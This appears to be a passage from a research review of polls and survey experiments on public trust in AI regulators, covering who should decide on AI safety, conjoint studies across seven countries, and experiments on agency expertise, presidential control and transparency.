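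Verasight's self-funded *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked who should generally have the final say when the government and an AI company disagree about safety. Among respondents, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the company, and 35% were unsure.

The table sets these answers side by side. A dash means that the published results include no such option.

| Poll and question | Government | Independent experts | Companies | International bodies |
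|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Nov–Dec 2025: trusted to make decisions about AI | Federal 20%, state and local 19% | 43% | 15% | 20% |
| Balara for Fox News, Dec 2025: should regulate AI | States 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% | – | 28% | – |
| Balara for Fox News, May 2026: should have a great deal of responsibility | Federal 51%, state 39% | – | 54% | – |
| Verasight, June 2026: should have the final say in safety disputes | 49% | – | 15% | – |
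| Navigator Research, Oct 2026: among the three most trusted to regulate AI | New federal agency 33% | 48% | 21% | 21% |

In Anthropic's poll, 71% of people wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, yet only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. These answers are compatible, because a person who distrusts officials may still prefer government oversight to leaving companies unsupervised. In the California survey, 71% did not trust big tech companies at all to serve society's interests when they develop data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government.

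People may support a regulator mainly because they distrust the companies, without believing that it will do a good job. Trust in government may also matter. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used an older national US survey, from 2023, and found more support for regulation among people who trusted the government and less among those who trusted AI companies. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey found no such link with trust in government.

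Distrust of companies extends to the rules they propose. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought these proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. A safety board set up by a developer will probably meet the same suspicion. However, 53% of voters in the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll saw AI companies' recent calls to slow development as a sign that the companies were willing to cooperate with the government on regulation. A person could hold both views, since a company can cooperate out of self-interest.

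The option "independent experts" has an advantage in these polls because it describes an ideal, without specifying who appoints the experts, who pays them or what happens when they disagree. Any real body would have to settle these questions, and each choice could reduce trust in it somewhat. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation employs specialists but belongs to the Commerce Department, so people might count it as either "independent experts" or "the federal government". Those two options are 23 points apart in Anthropic's poll.

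Trusting experts is also different from wanting to give them power. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, 29% of respondents put independent watchdogs with real power among their top three answers, compared with 47% for making companies legally liable for harm and 44% for putting safety ahead of growth.

### How answer options move the result

The tech industry came first in the Fox News poll of December 2025, while AI companies came last in Anthropic's poll, taken within weeks of it. Public opinion can't have changed that fast, so the difference must come mostly from the questions.

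Fox News reported no figure for independent experts, so voters who wanted someone with technical knowledge in charge may have chosen the tech industry instead. Its pollsters also divided government into states, Congress and the president. Together these had 61%, but none of them alone exceeded the industry's 28%. If the options had been "government" and "the tech industry", government might have come first.

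People can also think a company should do a job without trusting it to do so. Many think companies should be responsible for the safety of their own products, just as they expect a carmaker to fit working brakes, but would still want someone else to check. That could explain why 54% gave the industry a great deal of responsibility in May, and it fits the support for legal liability in Anthropic's poll.

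Support for federal regulators varies with how polls describe them. In Anthropic's poll, 20% trusted "the federal government", while in Navigator's, 33% chose a new federal agency that specializes in AI. Experts, companies and international bodies gained only one to six points from the first poll to the second, so the word "agency" may account for much of the 13-point difference, though the polls also differed in format and date. In the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74% supported creating a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. That poll offered voters no alternatives to the agency, and the word "bipartisan" answers a common objection in advance. The result indicates that such an agency would face little opposition in principle, but not that three-quarters of voters prefer an agency to independent experts.

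Leaving out a "neither" option can hide distrust of both parties. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better, and 97% picked one (51% the Democrats and 46% the Republicans). When AP-NORC asked a similar question in September and recorded those who trusted neither party, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. AP-NORC surveyed adults in general and Fox News only registered voters, who tend to have firmer party loyalties, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the 97% and 44% who chose a party.

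Verasight tested the effect of wording in a randomized experiment. Respondents read about a Senate proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. The proposal was supported by 69% of the 849 people who read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and by 64% of the 841 who read that the senator was Bernie Sanders. With groups of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of about five points, so naming a well-known left-wing politician may have made no difference.

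The September poll that ranked AI last of 13 issues calls for more caution. Gold reports that voters of both parties thought the public should decide the future of AI, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, but it is hard to imagine many people choosing the billionaires. The poll was also conducted for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whose failed campaign for Congress was a top target of the AI industry. Bores wants to "give the American people a say in how AI develops" (Gioino, 2026), which is close to what the poll found. People could get a say through elections, public comments or a mini-public, and agreeing that the public should decide doesn't show which of these would satisfy them.

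Other questions cover trust but not authority. On 13 November, for example, YouGov asked Americans to rate the trustworthiness of the leaders of major AI companies (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026).

### Party, age and country

Republicans are less eager for AI regulation than Democrats in every poll that reported both, but a majority of them still want more of it. Both parties also favor the federal government over the states to lead on regulation. In an Annenberg survey in February and March, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose the federal government, 15% of each party chose the states, and the rest weren't sure.

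American voters are split on international oversight of AI. In Fox News's May poll, 51% wanted the US to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and about six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. An international body would therefore start with less goodwill among Republicans than among Democrats, whatever its procedures.

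*AI Topline* (2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, found that AI itself is not a polarized issue but that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. An independent expert panel could therefore also lose some of its appeal across parties later if it looked like a group of university scientists, though the pollsters who asked about independent experts have not tested this.

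Views of "the government" also depend partly on who runs it. All these polls took place during Donald Trump's presidency, and in September only 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI, according to Labow. Democrats are the most supportive of regulation but are unlikely to have much confidence in this administration's regulators. A change of president could reverse the parties' positions even if the regulator stayed the same.

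The preferred regulator can also differ by age and sex. In Fox News's December poll, men and voters aged 65 and over preferred Congress, while women and younger voters preferred the tech industry. But in Verasight's survey, more adults under 30 (53%) than adults aged 65 and over (39%) thought the industry's own proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies.

This ranking reflects American opinion and may not hold elsewhere. Attitudes to AI differ between countries, which may affect how much restraint people will accept. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that, in a survey across many countries, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Americans were much gloomier in the Annenberg survey, though it asked a different question. Only 18% expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next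 ten years, and 39% expected a negative one. Bullock and colleagues cite research in Singapore that links people's acceptance of autonomous AI systems to their trust in the government to regulate them. A trusted regulator there might make people more willing to use AI, whereas much of the American demand for regulation seems to come from distrust.

### From a general power to a particular decision

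During the dispute over Fable 5, Verasight asked three survey questions about government power over AI companies. Support fell as the questions became more specific.

About 80% supported the general power to block risky systems, but only 49% supported giving the government the final say in a dispute with a company. Verasight then asked about the actual dispute, and only 30% trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge whether the model was safe.

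Most of the decline came from uncertainty rather than a shift towards the company, which only 14% trusted more. The first question's results don't include anyone who was unsure, since supporters and opponents add up to 100%. In the second question 35% were unsure, and in the third 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Among people who took a side, about 77% chose the government in general disputes and 68% in the Anthropic case. That is a much smaller drop, and some of it may reflect the difference between having the final say and being the better judge of safety. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) emphasized that Americans trusted the government twice as much as the company, which is true only of the minority who chose either.

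Low public awareness limits what all these polls can show. Only 51% of people in the Verasight survey had heard of Claude, Anthropic's main product, and about a quarter of those in the Annenberg survey had heard little or nothing about AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is probably far less familiar than either. None of the trust questions named it or any other institution that tests frontier models, so the answers describe attitudes to categories of institution. People could trust an actual institute more or less than its category once they learn about its staff and funding and see it make an unpopular decision.

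Opinions about AI are fairly stable. When the Annenberg researchers compared answers the same people gave four months apart about AI's effect on the country, the correlation was 0.64. People were not answering at random, but many had changed their minds somewhat. A prominent accident or a heavily disputed ruling could shift views further.

Verasight's question about the final say comes closest of any in the polls to measuring perceived legitimacy, because it concerns authority in a disagreement. But the disagreement is between the government and a company, and respondents lose nothing. To learn whether people would accept a decision they dislike, a pollster would have to ask those who relied on Fable 5 whether the government had the right to take it away and whether they looked for a way around the ban.

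## Experiments on how people want AI to be governed

Pollsters usually ask about one feature of AI regulation at a time, so a person who wants both safety and rapid innovation can say yes to both. A conjoint experiment requires that person to choose between them. The few experiments on AI governance suggest that people care much more about what AI rules are for than about who writes them.

### The aim of the rules and who writes them

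Lundgren and Tallberg ran the largest of these experiments in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. In each country, at least 2,000 adults took part, drawn from online panels balanced by age, gender and education. Each person compared three pairs of proposals on AI in the workplace, three on policing and three on warfare. Before each set, they read a short passage on the benefits and drawbacks, such as productivity gains and lost jobs. The proposals varied in their aim, who would write the rules and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

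On average, people preferred safety to innovation, governments to firms, and international rules to national ones. The gap between safety and innovation was 12 points, while the other two gaps were only about 3 points each. For example, when one proposal came from a government and the other from technology firms, people chose the government's about 53% of the time.

People who chose safety expressed a view about what regulation should achieve, which is closer to outcome favourability than to a belief about who has the right to decide. The preference for governments over firms is more relevant to legitimacy, but it was weak.

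Together, the three features still made some difference. Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that people would choose the most popular package (safety, government and international rules) about 59% of the time and the least popular (innovation, firms and national rules) about 41% of the time. They liken the first to the EU's AI Act and the second to current US policy, and conclude that US policy is out of step with public preferences, including those of Americans. But average support for the two packages differs by only about 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, and even the least popular averages about 4.5, above the midpoint of 4.

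Participants could not choose to have no regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an advocacy group's poll of 1,007 likely US voters in June, included that option in a series of forced choices. "No regulation" lost every time, and mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative.

### Differences between countries

The averages hide large differences between countries. In the table, a positive number means people preferred the first option in the column heading, and an asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

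| Country | Safety over innovation (points) | Government over firms (points) | International over national (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

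Safety was clearly the more popular aim in five countries. It also led in China and India, but the gap there could be due to chance. Without weighting, the gap is statistically significant in both countries. The weights correct for groups that rarely join online panels. In India, a few participants with little education counted up to 17 times as much as the average participant, which makes the estimates less certain.

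Chinese participants had by far the strongest preference for government control and were the only ones who preferred national rules. Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private regulators where the state is less able to handle complex technology, but they could not test this with only seven countries. A regulatory design that is popular in Britain or Germany may not be as popular in Brazil.

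Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, though two other surveys found more enthusiasm for cooperation. Fathom's *AI Governance*, a spring 2026 poll by a US non-profit, found that 49% preferred international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), while 41% preferred that the US keep full control of its own path. Coordination commits a country to less than internationally set rules do, which may explain part of the difference.

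Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organization, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that multinational and public-private partnerships were the most popular options, ahead of the US government and private firms. Many of the same people had said that the US should lead the world in AI and that Chinese leadership would worry them. However, the researchers asked who should "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, and a person might want a partnership to run such systems but a national regulator to inspect them.

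The most common answer in that survey was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat it as a sign of having no opinion, but people who distrusted every option would have given the same answer. The survey therefore can't show how many Americans would start out hostile to any overseer.

### Differences between uses of AI

Across the seven countries, the preference for safety was about as strong for work (12.1 points) and policing (11.8) as for warfare (13.7). The preference for international rules was about 2 points for work and policing but 5 for warfare, where one country's choices can most obviously endanger another.

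People preferred government rules to rules from technology firms by 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in warfare, but by only 0.6 points in the workplace, a difference that could be due to chance. The workplace figure is also an average across countries whose participants disagreed. Chinese participants favoured government rules there too, while Brazilians and South Africans leaned towards rules from firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people accept private authority more readily at work because firms are the main users of AI there.

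People most wanted governments to write the rules for AI in policing and war, where governments are also its main users. If neutrality had mattered most to them, they should have been warier of letting a government regulate its own police's use of AI. They may have thought that whoever uses a technology understands it best, or found it odd for a technology firm to make rules for the police or the army. The experiment had no third option, such as an independent body, so it can't establish why people preferred governments.

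That gap also limits what the experiment can show about safety institutes. Independent experts were the top choice in the US polls that listed them as an option, so a testing institute would want to know whether people see it as a group of experts or as part of the government. The experiment also left out how regulators would be appointed, whether they would hear objections and whether anyone could appeal. Private companies build and run frontier AI models, which in that respect most resemble the workplace case, so the public might prefer government control to company self-regulation less strongly than the policing result implies.

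### How firm the preferences are

People chose the proposal shown first about 56% of the time, almost 12 points more often than the second. This gap is as large as the one between safety and innovation and four times the one between governments and firms. It doesn't distort the averages, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions, but it suggests that many people had no strong preference between the proposals.

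Inattention explains only part of this. About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, and when Lundgren and Tallberg excluded them, the preferences became only slightly more pronounced.

The preference for governments also grew during the survey. It was about 4 points stronger in the second set of comparisons than in the first, and about 3 points stronger in the third than in the first. Since the overall average was 2.9 points, people must have favoured governments by only about half a point in the first set, when the question was new to them. They may have formed a view as they went along, or settled on a rule of thumb to get through the remaining questions.

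People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, favoured safety more strongly. People who trusted their government more had a stronger preference for government rules, but were no keener on regulation in general. Even people who trusted technology firms slightly preferred governments.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government rules was 8.6 points stronger. Officials and executives who design oversight bodies mostly belong to this group, so they may misjudge what the public will accept. The comparison was not part of the original research plan, so its results are more tentative than the main ones.

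### Who should answer for AI, and to whom

In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, a Chinese experiment, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the people who oversee AI. They asked 978 participants to imagine they were about to receive a welfare payment. An AI system would calculate the amount, and staff at the local social security bureau would confirm it. If something went wrong, a supervisory group could demand an explanation.

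The story had nine versions, which differed in who had to give the explanation (the AI system, its developers or the officials who operated it) and who sat in the group (political leaders, experts or citizens). Each participant read three, chosen at random. After each one, they rated on seven-point scales how much they trusted the arrangement, how fair it seemed and whether they accepted it.

The AI system in the story makes decisions about people, but the experiment varied details about the humans who supervise it, so the results are more relevant to oversight bodies than most research on decisions by AI. Participants trusted the arrangement most when officials were accountable for the system and least when the AI system itself was. They also trusted a group of citizens more than a group of political leaders or experts.

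Wang and colleagues had predicted that trust would be highest with experts, because they can understand the technology. Instead, it was 0.13 standard deviations lower with experts than with citizens, and no higher than with political leaders. They suggest that people may not see Chinese experts as independent, because they often have government ties, and that the Covid-19 pandemic may have further damaged trust in experts. If that is right, the American enthusiasm for "independent experts" depends on their independence, and a panel with visible ties to a ministry or an AI company could lose much of its appeal.

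Political leaders were about as acceptable as citizens in one case, when the developers had to answer to them. This case is the closest match to frontier AI, where a company answers to a government. But the finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and a company that calculates welfare payments for a city has much less power than a frontier developer.

All these effects are small. Trust was only 0.15 standard deviations higher when officials had to answer for the system than when its developers did. Because nothing goes wrong in their story, Wang and colleagues expect bigger effects after a scandal, but they did not test this. They excluded more than a third of the 1,672 people they recruited, mostly for failing to identify who was answering to whom. That check came after the story, so if some versions were more confusing than others, the remaining groups may no longer have been fully comparable.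 The participants were 31 years old on average and already had a basic understanding of AI.

### Types of citizen

Averages can also hide people who want different things from the same regulator. Hermanns et al. surveyed 292 people in the EU and the US and sorted them into four types according to their attitudes to AI regulation:

- "Apprehensive Aspirationals" understand the technology well, are sceptical of it and want strong safeguards.
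- "Confident Champions" are economically secure, trusting and optimistic about AI.
- "Traditional Timids" are older, know less about AI and are sceptical of it.
- "Permissive Pragmatists" are moderately enthusiastic about AI and oppose extensive government intervention.

European participants put more weight on precaution and fairness, and Americans on competence and performance. But people's type depended more on their knowledge of AI, confidence in their own abilities and social position than on where they lived. Hermanns et al. conclude that people judge regulation by combining input legitimacy (fair procedures, safeguards and accountability) with output legitimacy (effectiveness and innovation), rather than simply trading one for the other. If this is right, publishing a regulator's procedures might reassure an Apprehensive Aspirational but would do little for a Permissive Pragmatist,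 who objects to the amount of intervention.

This survey didn't randomly assign participants, so it describes what people say they value and can't show how they would respond to a change in procedure. Its 292 participants were spread over four types and two regions, with an average of fewer than 40 in each combination, so the regional comparisons are uncertain.

An experiment by Abendroth-Dias, in *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, suggests that the reason given for regulation also affects some people more than others. Abendroth-Dias randomly assigned 1,310 people in the EU and the US to read about disinformation, job losses or children's safety online. The passages on disinformation and children influenced conservatives' attitudes to regulation more than liberals', though liberals were more supportive overall. A regulator that presents its work as child protection might therefore gain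 some conservative support without changing its procedures.

Abendroth-Dias also found that political affiliation strongly predicted support for regulation, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg found no link with left–right ideology. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology by asking about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government, and people's answers to those questions may not reliably predict which party they follow on a new issue like AI.

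### Varying the design of an AI regulator

Two European teams have designed experiments that vary the make-up of an AI regulator. In *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, Rozas and Pérez-Durán showed 1,200 people in Spain profiles of an imaginary EU agency. The profiles differed in who sat on the agency's management board and ethics review committee, including how member states were represented and which interest groups took part. They also differed in whether the agency's decisions were binding. Because these features varied separately, the experiment can test whether people would trust an agency less if industry representatives sat on its ethics committee than if they sat on its board.

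In *Designing for trust*, Leidorf-Tidå and König (2026) varied how much different interest groups take part in regulating AI, using representative samples in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden. They reason that most people can't assess an AI system and must rely on a regulator, so trust in AI may depend on what people think of the regulator. Participants judged which arrangement would regulate AI most effectively, which measures output legitimacy but not whether people believe the regulator has the right to decide.

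*Elite-Public Perceptual Dynamics on AI Governance* uses a similar experiment to compare the views of public servants and ordinary citizens in South Korea. It could show whether the gap between elites and others also appears within a single country. The conference abstracts for these three experiments describe the designs but give no results, so for now the best evidence on the make-up of a regulator comes from agencies outside AI.

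### From preference to compliance

Researchers, including Lundgren and Tallberg, often justify studying these preferences by arguing that people comply with rules they like. Sargent and colleagues cite earlier research that links trust in institutions to compliance, and Wang and colleagues argue that perceived legitimacy determines whether people will, for example, hand over personal data to train AI systems. None of these researchers measured compliance.

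Lundgren and Tallberg cite six works for the claim, including Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law*, which is about people obeying authorities they consider legitimate, whether or not they like the rule. Someone who prefers safety-first regulation in a survey might still look for a way around a ban on a coding assistant they need for work the next day.

Even on generous assumptions, changing the design of AI rules would have only a small effect on compliance. This estimate assumes that preferring a design is the same as considering it legitimate, and that people's ratings of the proposals vary about as much as their answers on whether AI needs regulation (a standard deviation of 1.63 points). The 0.35-point gap between the most and least popular packages is then about 0.21 standard deviations (0.35 / 1.63). The larger of the two links from legitimacy to compliance in the New York police surveys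 was 0.25. Multiplying 0.21 by 0.25 suggests that changing the aim, authorship and level of the rules together would shift compliance by about 0.05 standard deviations.

Most participants in these experiments would also not have to obey the rules themselves. AI developers, who must submit models and delay releases, may want different things from a regulator than the public does. In *What drives trust in regulatory agencies*, an experiment with 752 decision-makers in six countries, including people from regulated organizations, trust depended on how well an agency performed and not on whether it was national or European. *Trust-Based Regulation*, by Verhoest, reports experiments on care and environmental regulation. When rules left room for discretion, regulated organizations and enforcement agencies tended to want lenient enforcement suited to the circumstances. Rule makers and interest groups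 were more likely to insist on clear rules and wider consultation. Neither project studied AI or recorded compliance, but together they suggest that a design chosen to please voters may not satisfy developers.

Voters' preferences matter more directly because they can affect which regulators politicians dare to create or abolish, though few people rank AI among their main concerns.

Public trust may not be necessary for regulation to work. Ortiz Quintairos Jorge (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship between Political Trust and AI Regulation*, argues that a capable regulator can be effective where political trust is low, provided it quickly and visibly shows its competence. Where trust is high but the regulator is weak, governments may get away with symbolic measures. The argument is theoretical and would be hard to test in a survey because competence has to be shown over time.

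The link to users' compliance would be easier to test. Researchers could give people a chatbot with its most powerful features switched off for two weeks, and randomly assign each person to be told that a government agency, an independent panel or the company itself had set the limit. They could then count how many people in each group tried a workaround that the researchers had left available.

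## Experiments on expertise, political control and openness in agencies

American judges and legal scholars disagree about what entitles an unelected agency to make rules. Some point to expert civil servants whom politicians can't easily fire. Others point to the public's chance to comment on draft rules. A third view, influential on the US Supreme Court, is that agencies get their legitimacy from the elected president who controls them. Each camp claims to know what the public will accept, but there was little evidence about public opinion until Feinstein's experiments in *Legitimizing Agencies*. The dispute matters for AI oversight because a testing institute could base its authority on its scientists, its consultations or the politician in charge of it.

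### The same rule, made in different ways

Feinstein recruited people online in 2022 and 2023 and analysed the answers of the 9,078 who passed four attention checks. Each person read one short story about a decision by a federal agency:

- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, banned most loans with annual interest rates above 36%.
- The Department of Transportation limited truck drivers to ten hours of work a day.
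- The Environmental Protection Agency let power plants release 10% more pollution, to make energy cheaper.

Every story gave the agency's main argument and its critics' reply, but the versions differed in how the agency had reached its decision. In the expertise version, the law required the agency to hire people for their training and not their political views, and nobody could punish them for disagreeing with political leaders. These employees wrote the rule and a technical report explaining it. In the public-comment version, the agency had to invite comments, spent months considering them, and wrote a report explaining why it disagreed with some. In the presidential version, the president chose an agency head who shared his priorities, could fire that person at any time, and called for the rule in a speech. White House aides then approved the rule.

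Two control groups read stories without these details. One story was very short, and the other included neutral facts about how agencies issue regulations. The longer story was used because people might take any long description as a sign of a careful agency.

Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the decision was legitimate, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each version raised or lowered the average rating compared with the longer control story. An asterisk marks a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

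| Agency | Control average | Expertise | Public comment | Presidential control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 5.44 | +0.22 | +0.15* | −0.27 |
| Department of Transportation | 5.57 | +0.19 | +0.11* | −0.04* |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 3.42 | +0.23 | +0.13* | +0.16* |

Expertise raised perceived legitimacy at all three agencies. The effects were 0.15 standard deviations for the consumer bureau, 0.13 for the transportation agency and 0.12 for the environmental agency, all below the 0.2 that researchers usually call a small effect.

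Public comment also raised the average rating each time, but by less. When Feinstein combined the results for the three agencies and allowed for the differences between them, the effect of public comment was of borderline statistical significance. Presidential control lowered the consumer bureau's rating and had no clear effect on the other two.

Feinstein calls expertise the clear winner, but the average rating for the expertise version was only 0.07 to 0.09 points higher than for the public comment version. People's answers varied so widely that this difference could be due to chance, even with all three agencies combined. An institute that can make only one reform therefore has a weak reason to choose independent experts over public consultation, and no good evidence that consultation is useless.

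The comparison with the longer control story is also flawed, because Feinstein added that story in 2023, a year after the others. Readers were therefore not assigned to it purely at random, and opinions of the agencies could have changed in the meantime. Compared with the short control story, which ran at the same time as the main versions, expertise had a larger effect, adding 0.35 points for the consumer bureau, 0.24 for transportation and 0.26 for the environment. The two comparisons have different weaknesses and both favour expertise, so this result is fairly secure.

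The expertise version combined qualifications, job protection and a written explanation, so it is harder to tell which of these made the difference. Feinstein gave a separate group the transportation stories and asked how much expertise the agency had used. The expertise version raised that rating by only about 0.3 points, whereas the public-comment version raised ratings of public involvement by more than 3 points. People, including those in the control groups, apparently assume that agencies use experts anyway, so Feinstein infers that his experiment underestimates the value of expertise. But the gain could also have come from the protection against politicians, or from the report giving reasons. The public-comment version also included such a report, but the presidential version did not.

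The decision probably mattered far more than any of these procedures. The pollution rule was rated about two points lower than the other rules, a gap roughly ten times the effect of expertise. Feinstein suggests that people disliked the policy, and cites a poll in which about 80% of Americans wanted tougher limits on power plants' carbon emissions. He did not vary the policy separately from the agency, so some of the gap may reflect views of the agencies. Even so, if a testing institute approves a model that most people want blocked, having excellent staff probably won't make up for it.

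### Legitimacy and agreement

To separate legitimacy from agreement, Feinstein also asked participants how far they supported the decision, and put the two questions in random order.

Ratings of legitimacy and support were closely correlated (0.83), but average legitimacy was higher in every version of every story. Across the expertise, public-comment and presidential versions, legitimacy averaged 4.92 and support 4.57. Feinstein takes this as a sign that some people considered a decision legitimate even though they disagreed with it. That is plausible, but "legitimate" may also just be an easier word to agree with than "support".

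Better evidence is that the expertise version raised the rule's perceived legitimacy but had no detectable effect on support for it. The same was broadly true of public comment. If people had called the rule legitimate only because experts convinced them it was a good rule, support should have risen too. The study could have missed a small rise, but the pattern fits the idea that procedure affects whether people think an agency has the right to decide without changing what they think of the policy.

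For an AI tester, this would mean that its scientists' credentials won't persuade a software firm that delaying a release was wise, but might make the firm slightly more willing to concede that the decision was the tester's to make. Feinstein measured opinions, not behaviour, so the results don't show whether the firm would then wait patiently.

### Presidential control and each president's voters

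Opposite reactions from a president's supporters and opponents might cancel out, making presidential control seem to have little effect overall. Feinstein could test this because half his participants had voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and half for Donald Trump, and he randomly set each story in either Biden's or Trump's term.

Trump voters rated the transportation rule 0.55 points higher, and the pollution rule 0.63 points higher, when they read that Trump had influenced it. They rated the transportation rule 0.42 points lower when they read that Biden had influenced it. Biden voters rated the lending rule 0.38 points lower when they read that Trump had influenced it. No other combination of voter, president and agency showed a clear effect, including Biden voters' ratings of rules Biden had influenced. Each comparison involved only a few hundred people, so repeating the experiment might produce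 different significant results.

Expertise was safer because it didn't reduce perceived legitimacy among either president's voters under either president, and in some stories both the president's supporters and his opponents valued it. One explanation Feinstein offers is that people will accept limits on their own side's influence if the other side faces the same limits. This lack of partisan backlash matters more than the small average effect for an AI regulator that has to outlast several changes of government, because its standing would depend less on who won the last election.

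Supporters of presidential control also say it makes agencies accountable, because the president answers to voters. In *Presidential Administration and the Accountability Illusion*, Feinstein (2025) tested this claim on 5,387 people, again split between Biden and Trump voters. They read about the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks and was considering either a ban on refusing loans to whole industries, such as gun manufacturing, or lending limits designed to reduce pollution. The control story contained neutral facts, such as the address of the agency's headquarters. Participants then rated how accountable the agency was "to people like you", from 1 to 7.

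Control by the president made the agency seem less accountable. The average rating was 3.82 in the control group and 3.43, about 0.2 standard deviations lower, among people who read that the president chose the agency's officials, could fire them at will and had aides review its rules. People who read about an agency protected from the president in all three respects gave an average rating of 3.67, and the difference from the control group could be due to chance. Feinstein suggests that people may think less of any agency once they have to consider how it makes policy.

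He also tested the president's powers one at a time. None differed clearly from the control story, but when compared directly, ratings were 0.30 points higher when civil servants whom the president had no role in hiring made the policy than when his appointees did. Limits on firing officials had a similar advantage of 0.25 points, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It made no clear difference whether the agency or the White House weighed the costs and benefits.

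Party loyalty explained little of this. A president's supporters saw the agency as more accountable than his opponents did, but reading about his powers over it did not raise their ratings. Ratings fell most clearly among Trump voters who read about Biden's powers, and Biden voters did not react as strongly to Trump's.

Accountability differs from legitimacy, since people may accept a judge's right to rule because the judge doesn't answer to voters. Still, in both sets of experiments, presidential control didn't reliably improve an agency's image. A link to an elected president therefore may not reassure the public about a testing institute inside a government department, like the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

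### Open meetings and written reasons

If written reasons were part of what helped the expert agencies, a body might gain legitimacy by explaining its decisions, even those it makes in private. Experiments on transparency have tested this more directly by comparing the effect of letting people see how a decision is made with the effect of giving them the reasons for it.

*When does transparency generate legitimacy?* (2014), by de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, used vignette experiments about decisions by representatives in schools to compare letting people see the decision-making process with explaining the reasons for the decision. An earlier version, *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (2011), reports that people were more willing to accept the way a decision was made if they could see the reasoning behind it, even without seeing the whole process. Decision-makers could increase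 this acceptance significantly by meeting in private and explaining their decision carefully afterwards. Opening the meeting improved on this only when it showed people arguing respectfully and rationally.

Few real meetings are likely to meet that standard, because officials bargain, lose patience and repeat their departments' positions, and spectators see all of it. An agency that tests AI would be taking a risk by broadcasting its deliberations, for a gain that a good written explanation might also achieve. But the researchers measured acceptance of the process, and people who accept a process can still reject the decision.

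Openness can also reduce legitimacy. De Fine Licht's doctoral thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandora's Box?* (2014), draws on five experiments and sets out four ways transparency might increase trust: it could improve decisions, seem fairer than secrecy, help people understand decisions, or make them feel that officials are answerable to them. In the experiments, transparency sometimes increased legitimacy but could reduce it when decisions concerned life and death. Again, giving people the reasons for a decision could work as well as more demanding kinds of openness, or better.

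In one of those experiments, with 1,032 participants, De Fine Licht (2014) compared policy areas directly. *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* reports that transparency did less for legitimacy where officials had to trade off human life and well-being. In health care, for example, a committee might refuse an expensive drug to one group of patients in order to treat another. People may accept in the abstract that someone has to make such choices, but recoil when they see how it is done.

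Frontier AI can present similar choices. Suppose a model would speed up vaccine research but also slightly increase the chance that someone could make a biological weapon. The testers would have to decide how much risk to accept, and a transcript of their discussion could make them look callous even if they were careful. This is only an inference from health care, because the experiments did not include AI.

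Openness may still matter to people. In a survey experiment on rules made by government agencies, Ruder and Woods (2020), in *Procedural Fairness and the Legitimacy of Agency Rulemaking*, found that perceived fairness was closely tied to procedures that make rulemaking more transparent. In Tyler's account, perceived fairness leads to legitimacy, but some of transparency's effect on perceived fairness may not carry through to legitimacy.

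Secrecy can damage an institution's legitimacy when someone else exposes it. Mackeviciute, in a thesis at Central European University, compared information that a city council had shared voluntarily with information that others had disclosed. Voluntary disclosure did not make the council's decision seem more legitimate, but a leak made it seem less so, because people concluded that the procedure was unfair and the council less trustworthy. If this pattern is general, the main benefit of openness is that it avoids the loss of legitimacy that follows when people discover that a body has hidden something.

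### Reasons that someone can check

An agency can write a persuasive explanation for a decision it made for other reasons. In the United States, courts provide some protection against this, since they can overturn a rule if the agency has not explained how the facts support its choice. The legal scholar Edward Stiglitz argues that procedural requirements like this one make agencies more trustworthy because judges can enforce them.

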